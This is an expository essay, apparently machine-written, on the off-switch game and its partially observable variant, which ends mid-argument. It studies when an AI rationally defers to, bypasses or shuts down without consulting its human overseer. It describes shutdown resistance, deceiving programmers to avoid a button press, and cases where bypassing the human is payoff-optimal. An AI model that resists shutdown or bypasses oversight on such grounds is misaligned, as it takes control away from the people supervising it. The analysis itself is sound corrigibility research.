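# The Shutdown Problem as a Common-Payoff Game Between a Human and an AI

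## The original off-switch game and why the AI defers in it

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI system that its operators can switch off, even when the system is capable enough to stop them. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of this problem, with two players, a human and an AI, and a single action that the AI could take. The AI can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. Both players receive the same payoff, so any outcome that is good for the AI is also good for the human.

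*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model and proved that an AI unsure about the payoff never does worse by waiting for a rational human to decide, and does strictly better if the action might turn out either good or bad. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) kept the shared payoff and the rational human but let each player see things that the other cannot. In this version, the best joint plan sometimes has the AI bypass the human, and giving the human better information can make the AI do so more often. The two results are consistent because the 2017 theorem relies on assumptions that do not all hold in the later game.

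### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

An AI can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose an agent's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so a plan that includes disabling the switch scores higher than one that leaves it alone. Much the same is true of almost any other goal. Simple programs don't pose this problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which cannot interfere with its own shutdown, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem arises with agents that could disable the switch, copy themselves to another server or talk their operators out of pressing the button.

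An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worked out what such a reward would have to achieve. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but have no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any machines or successor programs it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

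The second and third requirements conflict. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and gets 2 points for shutting down if somebody does. Lowering the chance of a press by one percentage point then raises its expected score by 0.08 points, so it will deceive the programmers to get that reduction if doing so loses it fewer than 0.08 points. If the shutdown reward is 20 points instead, the agent gains by getting itself switched off. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

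Utility indifference is a proposal to raise the shutdown reward to whatever the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues tested it and found two flaws. First, the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that the machinery it builds obeys the button. Second, the agent can gain by causing its own shutdown. Suppose its ordinary goal gives it a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation for shutdown rises to 10 and so does the expected reward. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still unsolved. Thornley later proved more general results, including that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents patient enough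 to be useful will accept losses now to prevent or cause a press of the button later.

In the 2017 game, a press of the button is evidence about whether the action was a good idea, whereas in all of the above it is just an event worth some number of points.

### Games with a common payoff

In a common-payoff game, the players always receive the same payoff as each other, whatever they do. *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's (2009) textbook on multiagent systems, gives the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely. Otherwise both lose. Their interests don't conflict, so they only need to coordinate.

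Coordination becomes harder when the players see different things. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation a player might make. An optimal policy pair is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected common payoff. It is like a plan two people agree on before going to separate rooms, where each learns something and has to act on it.

Every finite game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies that are both deterministic. Chu and Halpern give a short argument for this in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*. Since all players get the same payoff, all pairs of deterministic policies can be ranked by that payoff. A randomised pair only averages over deterministic ones, so it cannot beat the best of them. An optimal pair is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing policy alone,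 because any gain for one would be a gain for both. A Nash equilibrium need not be optimal, however, as an example below shows. The paper's main result is that finding the optimal pair in a large game can be very hard computationally, but the games here are small enough to check every pair by hand.

The off-switch game belongs to a family of common-payoff games that the Berkeley group had described a year earlier in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In these games, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the robot has to learn it from the human's actions.

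### The moves and the payoffs

The human in the off-switch game knows how good the action would be for her, but she cannot correctly write down her preferences as a formula. The AI therefore starts with only a probability distribution over the action's payoff, U.

1. Chance draws U from a distribution that both players know. The human learns U; the AI does not.
2. The AI acts, waits, or switches itself off. To act here means to bypass the off switch, by disabling it or in some other way.
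3. If the AI waited, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out the first step as a move by "Nature", a standard device in game theory that turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of a random draw. The common payoff depends on the two choices like this:

| The AI's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would allow the action |
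|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Only the top row has two different entries, because the human's choice affects the payoff only when the AI waits. The zero for shutdown is a convention, since only the difference in payoff between the action and no action matters.

### Why waiting never loses

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action when its payoff is U. If the AI waits, the players get U with probability π(U) and zero otherwise, so waiting is worth E[π(U)U] on average, where E stands for the AI's expectation over the possible values of U. Acting is worth E[U]. Switching off is worth 0. Without the human, then, the AI can get the larger of E[U] and 0, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as the difference:

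Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, waiting is the best choice. If it is negative, the AI does better on its own.

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and switches the AI off when U is negative. For such a human π(U)U is simply U when U is positive and zero when it is not, which one can write as max(U, 0). So

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, which is the first half of Theorem 1 in the paper. For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves these inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0, and therefore at least the larger of the two.

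For the second half, compare waiting with each alternative separately. Waiting beats acting by E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the human prevents. It beats shutdown by E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit that she lets through. Δ is the smaller of these two margins:

Δ = min( E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)] )

The first margin is positive if there is any chance that the action is harmful, and the second if there is any chance that it is beneficial. When the AI's beliefs leave room for both, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal choice. When they don't, Δ is zero. An AI certain that the action is good loses nothing by waiting, but it loses nothing by acting at once either, and the theorem gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. A tie like that is fragile: an AI that is sure of a good action should bypass any human who might press the switch by mistake. (The paper goes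 on to study a human who makes random errors, and there Δ can turn negative even for an uncertain AI.)

Take a case with numbers. Let U be +10 or −8 with equal chance.

- Acting gives ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1.
- Switching off gives 0.
- Waiting gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So Δ = 5 − 1 = 4. The other formula gives the same result, since the human prevents an average harm of 4 and allows an average benefit of 5, and the smaller of these is 4.

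Confidence shrinks the AI's incentive to defer without removing it. If the AI puts 99 per cent on +10 and 1 per cent on −8, acting is worth 9.82 and waiting 9.90, so Δ is 0.08. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the same pattern for an AI whose belief about U follows a bell curve. The incentive grows with the spread of the curve and falls as its mean moves away from zero in either direction. Δ is about 0.40 standard deviations when the mean is zero, and below 0.01 when the mean is two standard deviations from zero. An AI that is nearly certain still defers, but it gains so little that it would stop deferring if asking reduced the payoff even slightly.

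Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their theorem exactly analogous to a familiar result in decision theory, that an agent maximising expected payoff never loses, on average, by making a free observation before it chooses, and gains if the observation might change its choice. Suppose the AI could observe the sign of U for free and then decide alone. It would act when U is positive and switch off when U is negative, so its expected payoff would be E[max(U, 0)], the same as from waiting for the human. Δ is the value of that information. In the game the AI never sees the sign of U, but it doesn't need to, because the human already knows it and will make the choice the AI would have made.

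The example also shows why the analysis looks for optimal pairs rather than just any equilibrium. Suppose the human would press the switch every time the AI asked, and the AI always acts. Acting yields 1 and waiting would yield 0, so the AI is right to act. The human can't improve the outcome by changing her policy, because the AI never consults her. This pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it is worth 1, while the optimal pair is worth 5. Theorem 1 avoids this equilibrium by assuming that the human would choose well if the AI asked.

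The result does not depend on the details of the 2017 set-up. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send a signal about her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate her payoffs before it decides. A robot facing a fully rational human still never disables its off switch.

### A switch that lightning presses

The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the shutdown decision depends on U. Suppose that lightning decides instead of a person, and that a waiting AI survives with a fixed probability q, regardless of U. Waiting is then worth q × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it can never exceed the larger of the two, and Δ is at best zero. In the example, if q is one half, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 1, so the AI should disable the switch. If the expected payoff were negative, the AI should switch itself off immediately.

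The general formula separates the two effects. The value of waiting splits into

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)] × E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the human's permission goes along with the payoff. The first term is what lightning would give if it spared the AI as often as the human does. The rational human in the example allows the action half the time, just like the lightning, so the first term is 0.5. The covariance supplies the other 4.5. A human who pressed the switch at random would contribute no more than the weather.

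This also distinguishes the 2017 game from earlier attempts to tune a shutdown reward. An agent that treats the switch being pressed as a chance event can at best be indifferent to it, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues. The AI has a positive reason to leave the switch alone only if it is pursuing the human's payoff and believes that her choice is informed by that payoff.

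### What the proof assumes

Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough. They imagined a system with the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction, unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It has every reason to find out which, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game does not refute this. It rules the case out from the start, because the AI's uncertainty there is about the human's true payoff, and the AI knows correctly how her decision depends on that payoff. Several other things are true by assumption as well:

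- The human and the AI receive exactly the same payoff.
- The human is rational: if the AI asks, she makes the choice with the higher expected payoff.
- Feedback is free, so an action that the human has allowed is worth as much as the same action without asking.
- The game lasts one round, and the AI cannot learn about U from any other source before it chooses.
- Both players know the structure of the game, including the probabilities.
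- The human knows everything that the AI knows.

The last of these assumptions is easy to miss, because the AI's only uncertainty in the 2017 game is about the human's preference, which she knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that the two players may have different information about the world, but in the case they describe, the AI lacks a fact that the human has. A capable AI with more sensors and faster computation would often have facts that the human lacks. Garber and colleagues therefore drop this last assumption and keep the other five.

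## What changes when the AI knows something the human does not

In the 2017 game, the only uncertainty is about the action's payoff, which the human knows and the AI does not. Garber and colleagues replace that unknown number with a state of the world, of which each player sees only a part. For example, the AI might see that a piece of code has a fault, while only the human knows which computer it will run on.

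### The partially observable off-switch game

A partially observable off-switch game, or PO-OSG, has four ingredients:

- a finite set of states, where a state S settles everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences
- a prior, which gives the probability of each state before anyone has seen anything
- an observation rule, which gives, for each state, the probability of every pair of observations that the human and the AI might make
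- two payoff functions, u_a(S) for when the action happens in state S and u_o(S) for when it does not

Play then goes as follows.

1. Chance draws a state from the prior and a pair of observations from the observation rule. Each player sees only their own observation.
2. The AI acts, waits, or switches itself off.
3. If the AI waited, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.
4. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action happened and u_o(S) if it did not.

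The observation rule specifies the two players' observations as a pair because they may be related, as with two cameras in the same room. Observations can also be noisy, and even both together may leave the state uncertain.

The AI's policy assigns one of its three moves to each observation it could make, and the human's policy assigns a yes or a no to each of hers. When the AI asks, the human learns only that it has asked, because the question is the same whatever the AI saw. Her answer can therefore depend only on her own observation.

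The 2017 game is the special case in which the state is the number U, the human observes U, and the AI's observation does not depend on U. The other assumptions are the same in both games. For example, asking first does not reduce the payoff from an action, which is u_a(S) whether or not the AI had permission.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues show with a small example that these changes are enough to make a cooperative AI bypass a rational human. A person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The AI can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or switch itself off without running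 it.

The four combinations of version and code are equally likely. If the code does not run, the payoff is 0. If it does, the payoff is:

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Code that is compatible with the computer deletes the files, and does so faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer. Legacy code on a version 2.0 computer doesn't delete the files but does little harm.

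Suppose first that the AI always asks. On version 1.0, the human faces +3 or −5 with equal chance, which averages −1, so she says no and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5 with equal chance, which averages +2, so she says yes. The two versions are equally likely, so the plan's expected payoff is 1. No plan in which the AI always asks does better, because she gives the best answer for each version.

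Suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and still asks about modern code, while the human gives the same answers as before. Legacy code earns +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code earns 0 on version 1.0, because the human refuses it, and +5 on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

This plan has a higher payoff than any other. To check this, we only need to find the AI's best reply to each of the human's four policies, rather than compare all 36 pairs of the AI's nine policies with the human's four.

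| The human says yes on | AI's best move with legacy code | AI's best move with modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither version | act | any | 1/2 |
| version 1.0 only | wait | act or switch off | 3/4 |
| version 2.0 only | act | wait | 7/4 |
| both versions | act or wait | any | 1/2 |

In this example, the pair's best expected payoff is 7/4. If the AI has to wait whatever it sees, the best they can get is 1, so always deferring lowers their best expected payoff by 3/4. If both players knew both facts, they would run the code only in the two good cases, and their expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

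The AI bypasses the human even when it is uncertain about the outcome. When it runs legacy code, it does not know which version the computer has, and the code fails half the time. In the 2017 game, an AI with the same beliefs, +3 or −1 at even odds, would ask. Acting would earn it 1 on average, and asking would earn it 3/2, because a human who knew the payoff would allow the +3 and stop the −1.

The human in the File Deletion Game does the reverse. When the code is legacy, she says no on version 1.0, where it would earn +3, and yes on version 2.0, where it loses 1. Asking about legacy code is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −1/2. In the notation of the 2017 game, the incentive to wait is Δ = −1/2 − 1 = −3/2. The covariance between her permission and the payoff, which was the AI's whole reason to defer in that game, is −1 for legacy code. Waiting for a switch that blocked the action at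 random half the time would be better, with an expected payoff of +1/2.

The human has made no mistake. Under the optimal plan the AI asks only about modern code, so she can infer from a question that the code is modern. She is then right to refuse it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. These answers are bad for legacy code, but she has to answer the same way for both kinds, so she gives the answers that suit the kind the AI asks about.

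The AI's choices are also optimal. With legacy code, acting is worth 1 on average, switching off 0, and asking −1/2. With modern code, acting and switching off are both worth 0, while asking is worth 5/2. So neither player could improve the plan by changing only their own policy.

Team decision theory studies problems of this kind, in which agents share an objective but cannot share what they know. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) credits the economist Jacob Marschak with introducing it. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that a team's optimal strategy must be "person-by-person optimal", meaning that it satisfies the Nash condition.

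In the File Deletion Game, the best plan in which the AI always asks fails this test, because the AI could raise the plan's value from 1 to 7/4 by no longer asking about legacy code. Both players would gain from the change, since they share the same payoff.

### Which outcomes the pair can reach

The three plans so far differ only in when the code runs.

| Version and code | Payoff if it runs | Both know everything | AI always asks | Optimal plan |
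|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | +3 | runs | – | runs |
| 1.0, modern | −5 | – | – | – |
| 2.0, legacy | −1 | – | runs | runs |
| 2.0, modern | +5 | runs | runs | runs |
| Expected payoff | | 2 | 1 | 7/4 |

Garber and colleagues explain their results by noting that what the players know determines the sets of states in which they can make the action happen, and that an optimal policy pair picks the best of those sets.

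Each available set consists of the cells in the payoff table where the action happens, given a strategy for the AI and one for the human. The table has a column for each thing the AI might see and a row for each thing the human might see. If the AI acts after an observation, the action happens in every cell of that column. If it switches itself off, the action happens in none of them. If it waits, the action happens only in the rows where the human says yes. Since she cannot see which column she is in, those rows are the same for every column in which the AI waits.

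In the File Deletion Game, the ideal pattern fills the legacy column only in row 1.0 and the modern column only in row 2.0. Because neither column is completely full or empty, the AI would have to wait in both. On a version 1.0 computer, the human would then have to approve legacy code and reject modern code without being able to tell them apart. The two players therefore cannot achieve the ideal pattern, however well they plan.

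A table with four cells has 16 possible patterns, and the players can produce 14 of them. They cannot produce the two diagonals, where each type of code runs on exactly one version, and that version is different for each type. The ideal pattern is one of these diagonals.

An AI that always waits has far fewer options, because every column must have the same rows filled. Only four patterns are possible: no cells, all cells, the top row or the bottom row. An AI that never waits also has four, made up of complete columns. The optimal plan fills the legacy column and one cell of the modern column, so the AI has to act unilaterally in the legacy case and ask the human in the modern case.

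Always deferring therefore loses no expected payoff exactly when one of the best reachable patterns consists of complete rows. This condition always holds in the 2017 game because the AI sees the same thing in every state. The table then has only one column, so each row is a single cell and every pattern consists of complete rows. A waiting AI can therefore reach every pattern, including the ideal one. This is Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in another form.

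The same thing happens if the human in the File Deletion Game can also read the code. The table then has four rows instead of two, one for each case she can distinguish, and she can say yes in exactly the two good cases. The AI can always ask, and this plan earns 2. If the AI could see the version instead, the table would have four columns, and the AI could earn 2 without ever asking.

For larger games it helps to write this as a formula. For each cell, where the human sees h and the AI sees a, let

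D(h, a) = P(h, a) × E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | h, a]

For each cell, D is the probability of the cell times the average gain from taking the action there. The average is over whatever the two observations leave uncertain about the state. The expected payoff of any plan is E[u_o(S)] plus the sum of D over the filled cells.

Now fix the set R of rows on which the human says yes. The AI can deal with each column separately, and the most that column a can contribute is

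max( 0, Σ_h D(h, a), Σ_{h in R} D(h, a) )

The three entries are the values of switching off, acting and waiting. The best plan uses whichever R makes the total over all columns largest. If the AI must always wait, only the third entry is available, and the human does best to say yes on every row with a positive total. That plan adds

Σ_h max( 0, Σ_a D(h, a) )

In the File Deletion Game, D is 3/4 and −5/4 in the top row, and −1/4 and 5/4 in the bottom row. The rows sum to −1/2 and 1, so always waiting earns 1, as before.

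Choosing R is hard because the same set of answers must be used for every column in which the AI waits. The number of candidates for R doubles with each additional thing the human might observe. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Even when the ideal is achievable, an AI may have to bypass the human to reach it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) presents a model of oversight in which this happens. Only the human knows how she values the possible outcomes, and only the AI knows the quality of its proposal. In the one-round version, a plan specifies which proposal qualities lead the AI to ask and which preferences lead the human to step in when asked. She therefore intervenes only when both conditions are met.

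In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The robot can use its cameras and force sensors to detect whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The operator may want to stop the robot if the bracket is damaged, or she may be content to go ahead either way. The chance of damage is 30 per cent. For an operator who would want to stop the robot if the bracket is damaged, the retrieval is worth +430 on a sound shelf and −840 on a damaged one.

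Tong charges for asking, but suppose asking is free, as in the PO-OSG. If the robot always asks, this operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from saying yes and 0 from saying no, so she always says yes, and sometimes the stack comes down. If the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged, she says no every time it asks, and her average payoff rises to 0.7 × 430 = 301.

This plan is ideal. When the shelf is sound, both kinds of operator are content for the robot to act, so it acts without asking. When the shelf is damaged, the robot waits, and an operator who minds stops it. Always asking would be worse, because an operator who minds would have to say yes for a sound shelf and no for a damaged one, and she cannot see the shelf.

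Tong also gives a software version. A coding agent proposes to restructure a company's login system. It has read the code and knows that the change would expose a timing bug and cause login failures when many people use the system at once. Its supervisor, a chief executive with no technical background, knows how she weighs reliability against speed but could not find the bug herself. This division of knowledge is ordinary between a specialist and a manager, though the example doesn't show that real systems often have payoffs of the required shape.

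### When the AI should switch itself off

In every example so far, an AI that does not defer takes the action. It can also be optimal for the AI to switch itself off without asking, as a simple symmetry shows.

Take any PO-OSG and exchange its two payoff functions, so that the players now receive u_o(S) if the action happens and u_a(S) if it does not. Then translate each plan for the old game into a plan for the new one:

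- where the AI acted, it now switches itself off, and where it switched itself off, it now acts
- where the AI waited, it still waits
- where the human said yes, she now says no, and where she said no, she now says yes

Under the translated plan, the action happens exactly when it did not happen under the original. The payoffs are also swapped, so both plans earn the same in every state. Optimal plans therefore translate into optimal plans, and the AI waits on the same observations in both games.

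When u_o is zero, this exchange amounts to reversing the sign of every payoff. The new game pays 0 if the action happens and u_a(S) if it does not. Subtracting u_a(S) from both payoffs makes the action pay −u_a(S) and inaction pay 0. The players' choices do not affect the state, so the subtraction lowers the value of every plan by the same amount, E[u_a(S)], and their ranking stays the same.

Applied to the File Deletion Game, the reversal gives these payoffs for taking the action:

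| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −3 | +5 |
| 2.0 | +1 | −5 |

This example is a new calculation from Garber and colleagues' definition and does not appear in their paper. If the AI always asks, the human says yes on version 1.0, where the expected payoff is (−3 + 5)/2 = 1, and no on version 2.0, where it is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. This plan is worth 1/2. In the optimal plan, the AI switches itself off when it sees legacy code and asks when it sees modern code, and the human still says yes only on version 1.0. The action happens in one case out of four and earns +5, so this plan is worth 5/4.

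With legacy code, asking would have an expected payoff of ½ × (−3) + ½ × 0 = −3/2, because she would approve the action on the version where it does harm. Acting would have an expected payoff of −1, and switching off has a payoff of 0. Both plans have expected payoffs 1/2 lower than their counterparts in the original game, since E[u_a(S)] there is 1/2. Always deferring still lowers the expected payoff by 3/4.

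The reversed game can describe a situation in which the code runs unless someone intervenes, and the AI's available action is to cancel it. Cancelling legacy code on version 1.0 forgoes a gain of 3, cancelling modern code there avoids a loss of 5, and the other payoffs in the table are reversed in the same way. An AI that switches itself off when it sees legacy code lets that code run without asking anyone, as the AI did in the original game by acting. Whether an AI that fails to defer acts unilaterally or shuts itself down can therefore depend solely on what happens by default.

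The same result can occur without reversing the signs. In the original game, let legacy code on version 2.0 do damage worth 4 instead of 1. Running legacy code unasked now averages −1/2 and asking about it averages −2, so the AI should switch itself off when it sees legacy code and go on asking about modern code. This plan averages 5/4, compared with 1/4 for always asking. More generally, the AI should run legacy code unasked if the damage is less than 3 and switch itself off if it is more. Asking about legacy code is never optimal, however large the damage, because the human would still say yes on exactly the version where the damage occurs.

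In a larger example from Garber and colleagues, self-shutdown is what the AI does most of the time. They use the game in a proof about messages, but their analysis begins with the case in which the players send none. The human sees one of four numbers, the AI sees one of five letters, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. The action does good in only eight of them, and in the other twelve its payoff is −30:

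| AI sees | Action does good if the human sees | Payoff in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 or 3 | +10 |
| A | 1 or 2 | +1 |
| B | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 or 4 | +1 |
| D | 3 | +1 |

A single −30 outweighs the gains from all eight good combinations, which total 26. A plan that misses either +10 can collect at most 16. A good plan should therefore take both +10s and avoid every −30, and only one plan does so. When the AI sees X, the outcome could be good or terrible, so it has to wait for the human, who has to say yes on 1 and 3 and no on 2 and 4. That fixes her answers for every other letter too. With each of A to D, one of the two numbers she says yes to brings a −30, so waiting would be disastrous and acting would be even worse. The AI therefore switches itself off on A, B, C and D, or four times out of five, and the plan earns 20/20 = 1 on average.

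If this AI always asked instead, saying yes would lose on average no matter which number the human saw, so she would refuse every time and earn 0. It makes sense for her to say yes on 1 and 3 only because the AI never asks her about the other letters. By not asking about those letters, the AI gives up six small gains that the two could have shared.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the AI in their 2017 game has no incentive to switch itself off when the human is rational, since asking her can never turn out worse than 0, the payoff from switching off. Self-shutdown becomes optimal only if the human can make mistakes. An AI that expects its action to do harm should then switch itself off if she seems likely enough to allow the action by mistake.

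In the reversed File Deletion Game, the human makes the best choice she can with her information, she and the AI want the same thing, and there is no penalty for asking. The AI still does better to switch itself off than to ask her, because it knows something she cannot take into account when she answers.

This kind of self-shutdown differs from the shutdown-seeking that worried Soares and colleagues, whose agent caused its own shutdown because it received a reward for being off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the general point that, under Thornley's conditions, an agent that can change the chance of a button press will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The AI in the PO-OSG also prefers to be off when it sees legacy code in the reversed game, but it has no separate reward for shutdown. It receives 0 when the action does not happen because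 the human also receives 0.

Even so, the behaviour conflicts with the usual list of requirements for a corrigible AI. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates one of Soares and colleagues' requirements as a ban on incentives for self-shutdown. Its adapted version of the PO-OSG penalises the AI as much for switching itself off as for acting without permission. An AI that plays the reversed game optimally breaks this rule whenever it sees legacy code.

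How serious that is depends partly on what "off" means, which can't be determined from a game with one round and one possible action. In such a game, an AI that shuts down for good would earn the same payoff as one that quietly drops a single proposal and stays on for the next request. In Tong's model, "off" has the milder meaning: it cancels one round's proposal, and the AI is back in the next. Read that way, self-shutdown looks much like the discretion of an assistant who doesn't bring every idea to the boss. But the human still loses the chance to approve the action, which would have earned +1 in the reversed game when the code is legacy and the computer runs version 2.0.

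## Why giving the human more information can make the AI defer less

The AI in the File Deletion Game bypasses the human because it can read the code and she cannot. Giving the human enough information, or withholding enough from the AI, fixes this. But a partial change of either kind can make the AI defer to her less often than before.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

The AI's observation is redundant if it adds no information about the state S to what the human's observation provides. In symbols, P(S | h, a) = P(S | h) for every h the human might see and every a the AI might see. A redundant observation can still be private. Suppose the human reads a thermometer and the AI sees a blurred photograph of the dial. She can't work out exactly what the AI sees, but the photograph adds nothing to her reading.

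Garber and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.3 that if the AI's observations are redundant, some optimal policy pair has the AI always waiting, and that if the human's observations are redundant, some optimal policy pair has the AI never waiting.

The payoff table gives a short proof. Recall that D(h, a) is the probability of a cell times the average gain from taking the action there. When the AI's observation is redundant, the average gain depends only on what the human sees, so

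D(h, a) = P(h) × P(a | h) × E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | h]

No row then contains both a gain and a loss. If the AI always waits and the human says yes on exactly the rows with a gain, the pair collects every gain and avoids every loss. No plan could do better, even if the players pooled all they knew. When the human's observation is redundant, no column contains both a gain and a loss, so the AI can act on the columns with gains and switch itself off on those with losses.

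This extends the 2017 theorem to cases where neither player knows the payoff. Even if the human is quite unsure whether the action is a good idea, deferring to her doesn't lower the expected payoff as long as the AI has no evidence that she lacks.

The same reasoning applies to individual observations. Suppose the AI usually can't tell which version the human's computer runs, but sometimes finds a log file that lists it. When it finds the log, it can predict her answer and act on it, so it doesn't need to ask.

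Both halves of the proposition establish only that some optimal pair has the stated form. In their introduction, Garber and colleagues make the stronger claim that a rational AI always waits for a human who knows more than it does and never waits for one who knows less. That doesn't follow, because the AI may be indifferent between waiting and not waiting. Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game sees both the version and the code, and the payoff of legacy code on version 2.0 is +1 instead of −1. The AI's observation is redundant, so always asking is optimal. But legacy code is now beneficial on both versions, so running it without asking is also optimal.

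The other half also allows ties. With the original payoffs, if the AI sees both facts and the human sees only the version, the AI can earn the ideal payoff of 2 without asking anything. It can also earn 2 by deciding about legacy code itself and asking the human about modern code. She refuses modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. Under this second policy, the AI asks half the time, even though it already knows her answer.

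### What counts as more information

Between these extremes, each player knows something the other doesn't. To ask whether the AI defers more as the human learns more, we need to define when one set of observations is more informative than another.

The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard account of when one experiment is more informative than another for a single decision maker. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls a first experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, the statistician can use the first to match any expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever suitable noise turns the first experiment's results into the second's, but he proved the converse only for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending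 the converse to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, and proves it without the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

Adding noise in this sense is called garbling, and it includes leaving out detail. Someone who sees "version 1" has a garbled view of what someone else sees as "version 1.0" or "version 1.1". Many pairs of observations can't be ranked by how informative they are. For example, seeing the version is neither more nor less informative than seeing the code, since no amount of noise turns one into the other.

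With two players there are two observations to garble, and what one player sees may be a clue to what the other sees. In *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) studied how the best payoff in such games depends on the players' information, and Garber and colleagues take their definition of "more informative" from that paper. A garbling is independent if each player's observation gets its own noise, regardless of what the other player saw. It is coordinated if it is a mixture of independent garblings. For example, the roll of a die that both players see may determine how much noise each observation gets, but the noise in one player's observation still can't depend on what the other player saw. One set of observations is more informative than another if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second.

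Garber and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 shows that more informative observations never lower the best expected payoff. Players with clear observations can imitate players with noisy ones by rolling the shared die, blurring their own observations accordingly, and following whatever plan was best for the blurred ones. This earns the same expected payoff as before the observations improved. The imitation is a randomised plan, and some deterministic plan always does at least as well.

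Garber and colleagues also use the theorem to prove Proposition 4.3. If the AI's observation is a noisy version of the human's, replacing it with an exact copy of hers can't lower the best payoff. With identical observations, the human can make every decision herself, so it is optimal for the AI to always wait. A plan in which the AI always waits doesn't depend on what the AI observes, so it has the same payoff in the original game and must be optimal there too.

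Shared payoffs are essential to the theorem. In other games, extra information can hurt the player who gets it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information. In these games, only one combination of payoffs is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could get more without someone else getting less. Common-payoff games meet this condition because the highest shared payoff is best for everybody.

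Garber and colleagues also state the converse of their theorem, that if one set of observations gives a best payoff at least as high as another's in every PO-OSG, it must be more informative. They call the whole theorem a direct corollary of the result by Lehrer and colleagues, but that result covers common-interest games in general, while off-switch games are a narrow class with only two outcomes. This difference matters because proving the converse may depend on games outside the narrow class. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022), for example, proves the converse of a later theorem of the same kind using games in which each player has as many moves as there are possible observations.

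A small counterexample shows that the converse fails for off-switch games. There are three states, and the AI sees nothing. Compare two views the human might have:

- All or nothing: with probability one half she learns the state exactly, and otherwise she learns nothing.
- Elimination: she always learns that one particular state is false, chosen at random from the two false ones.

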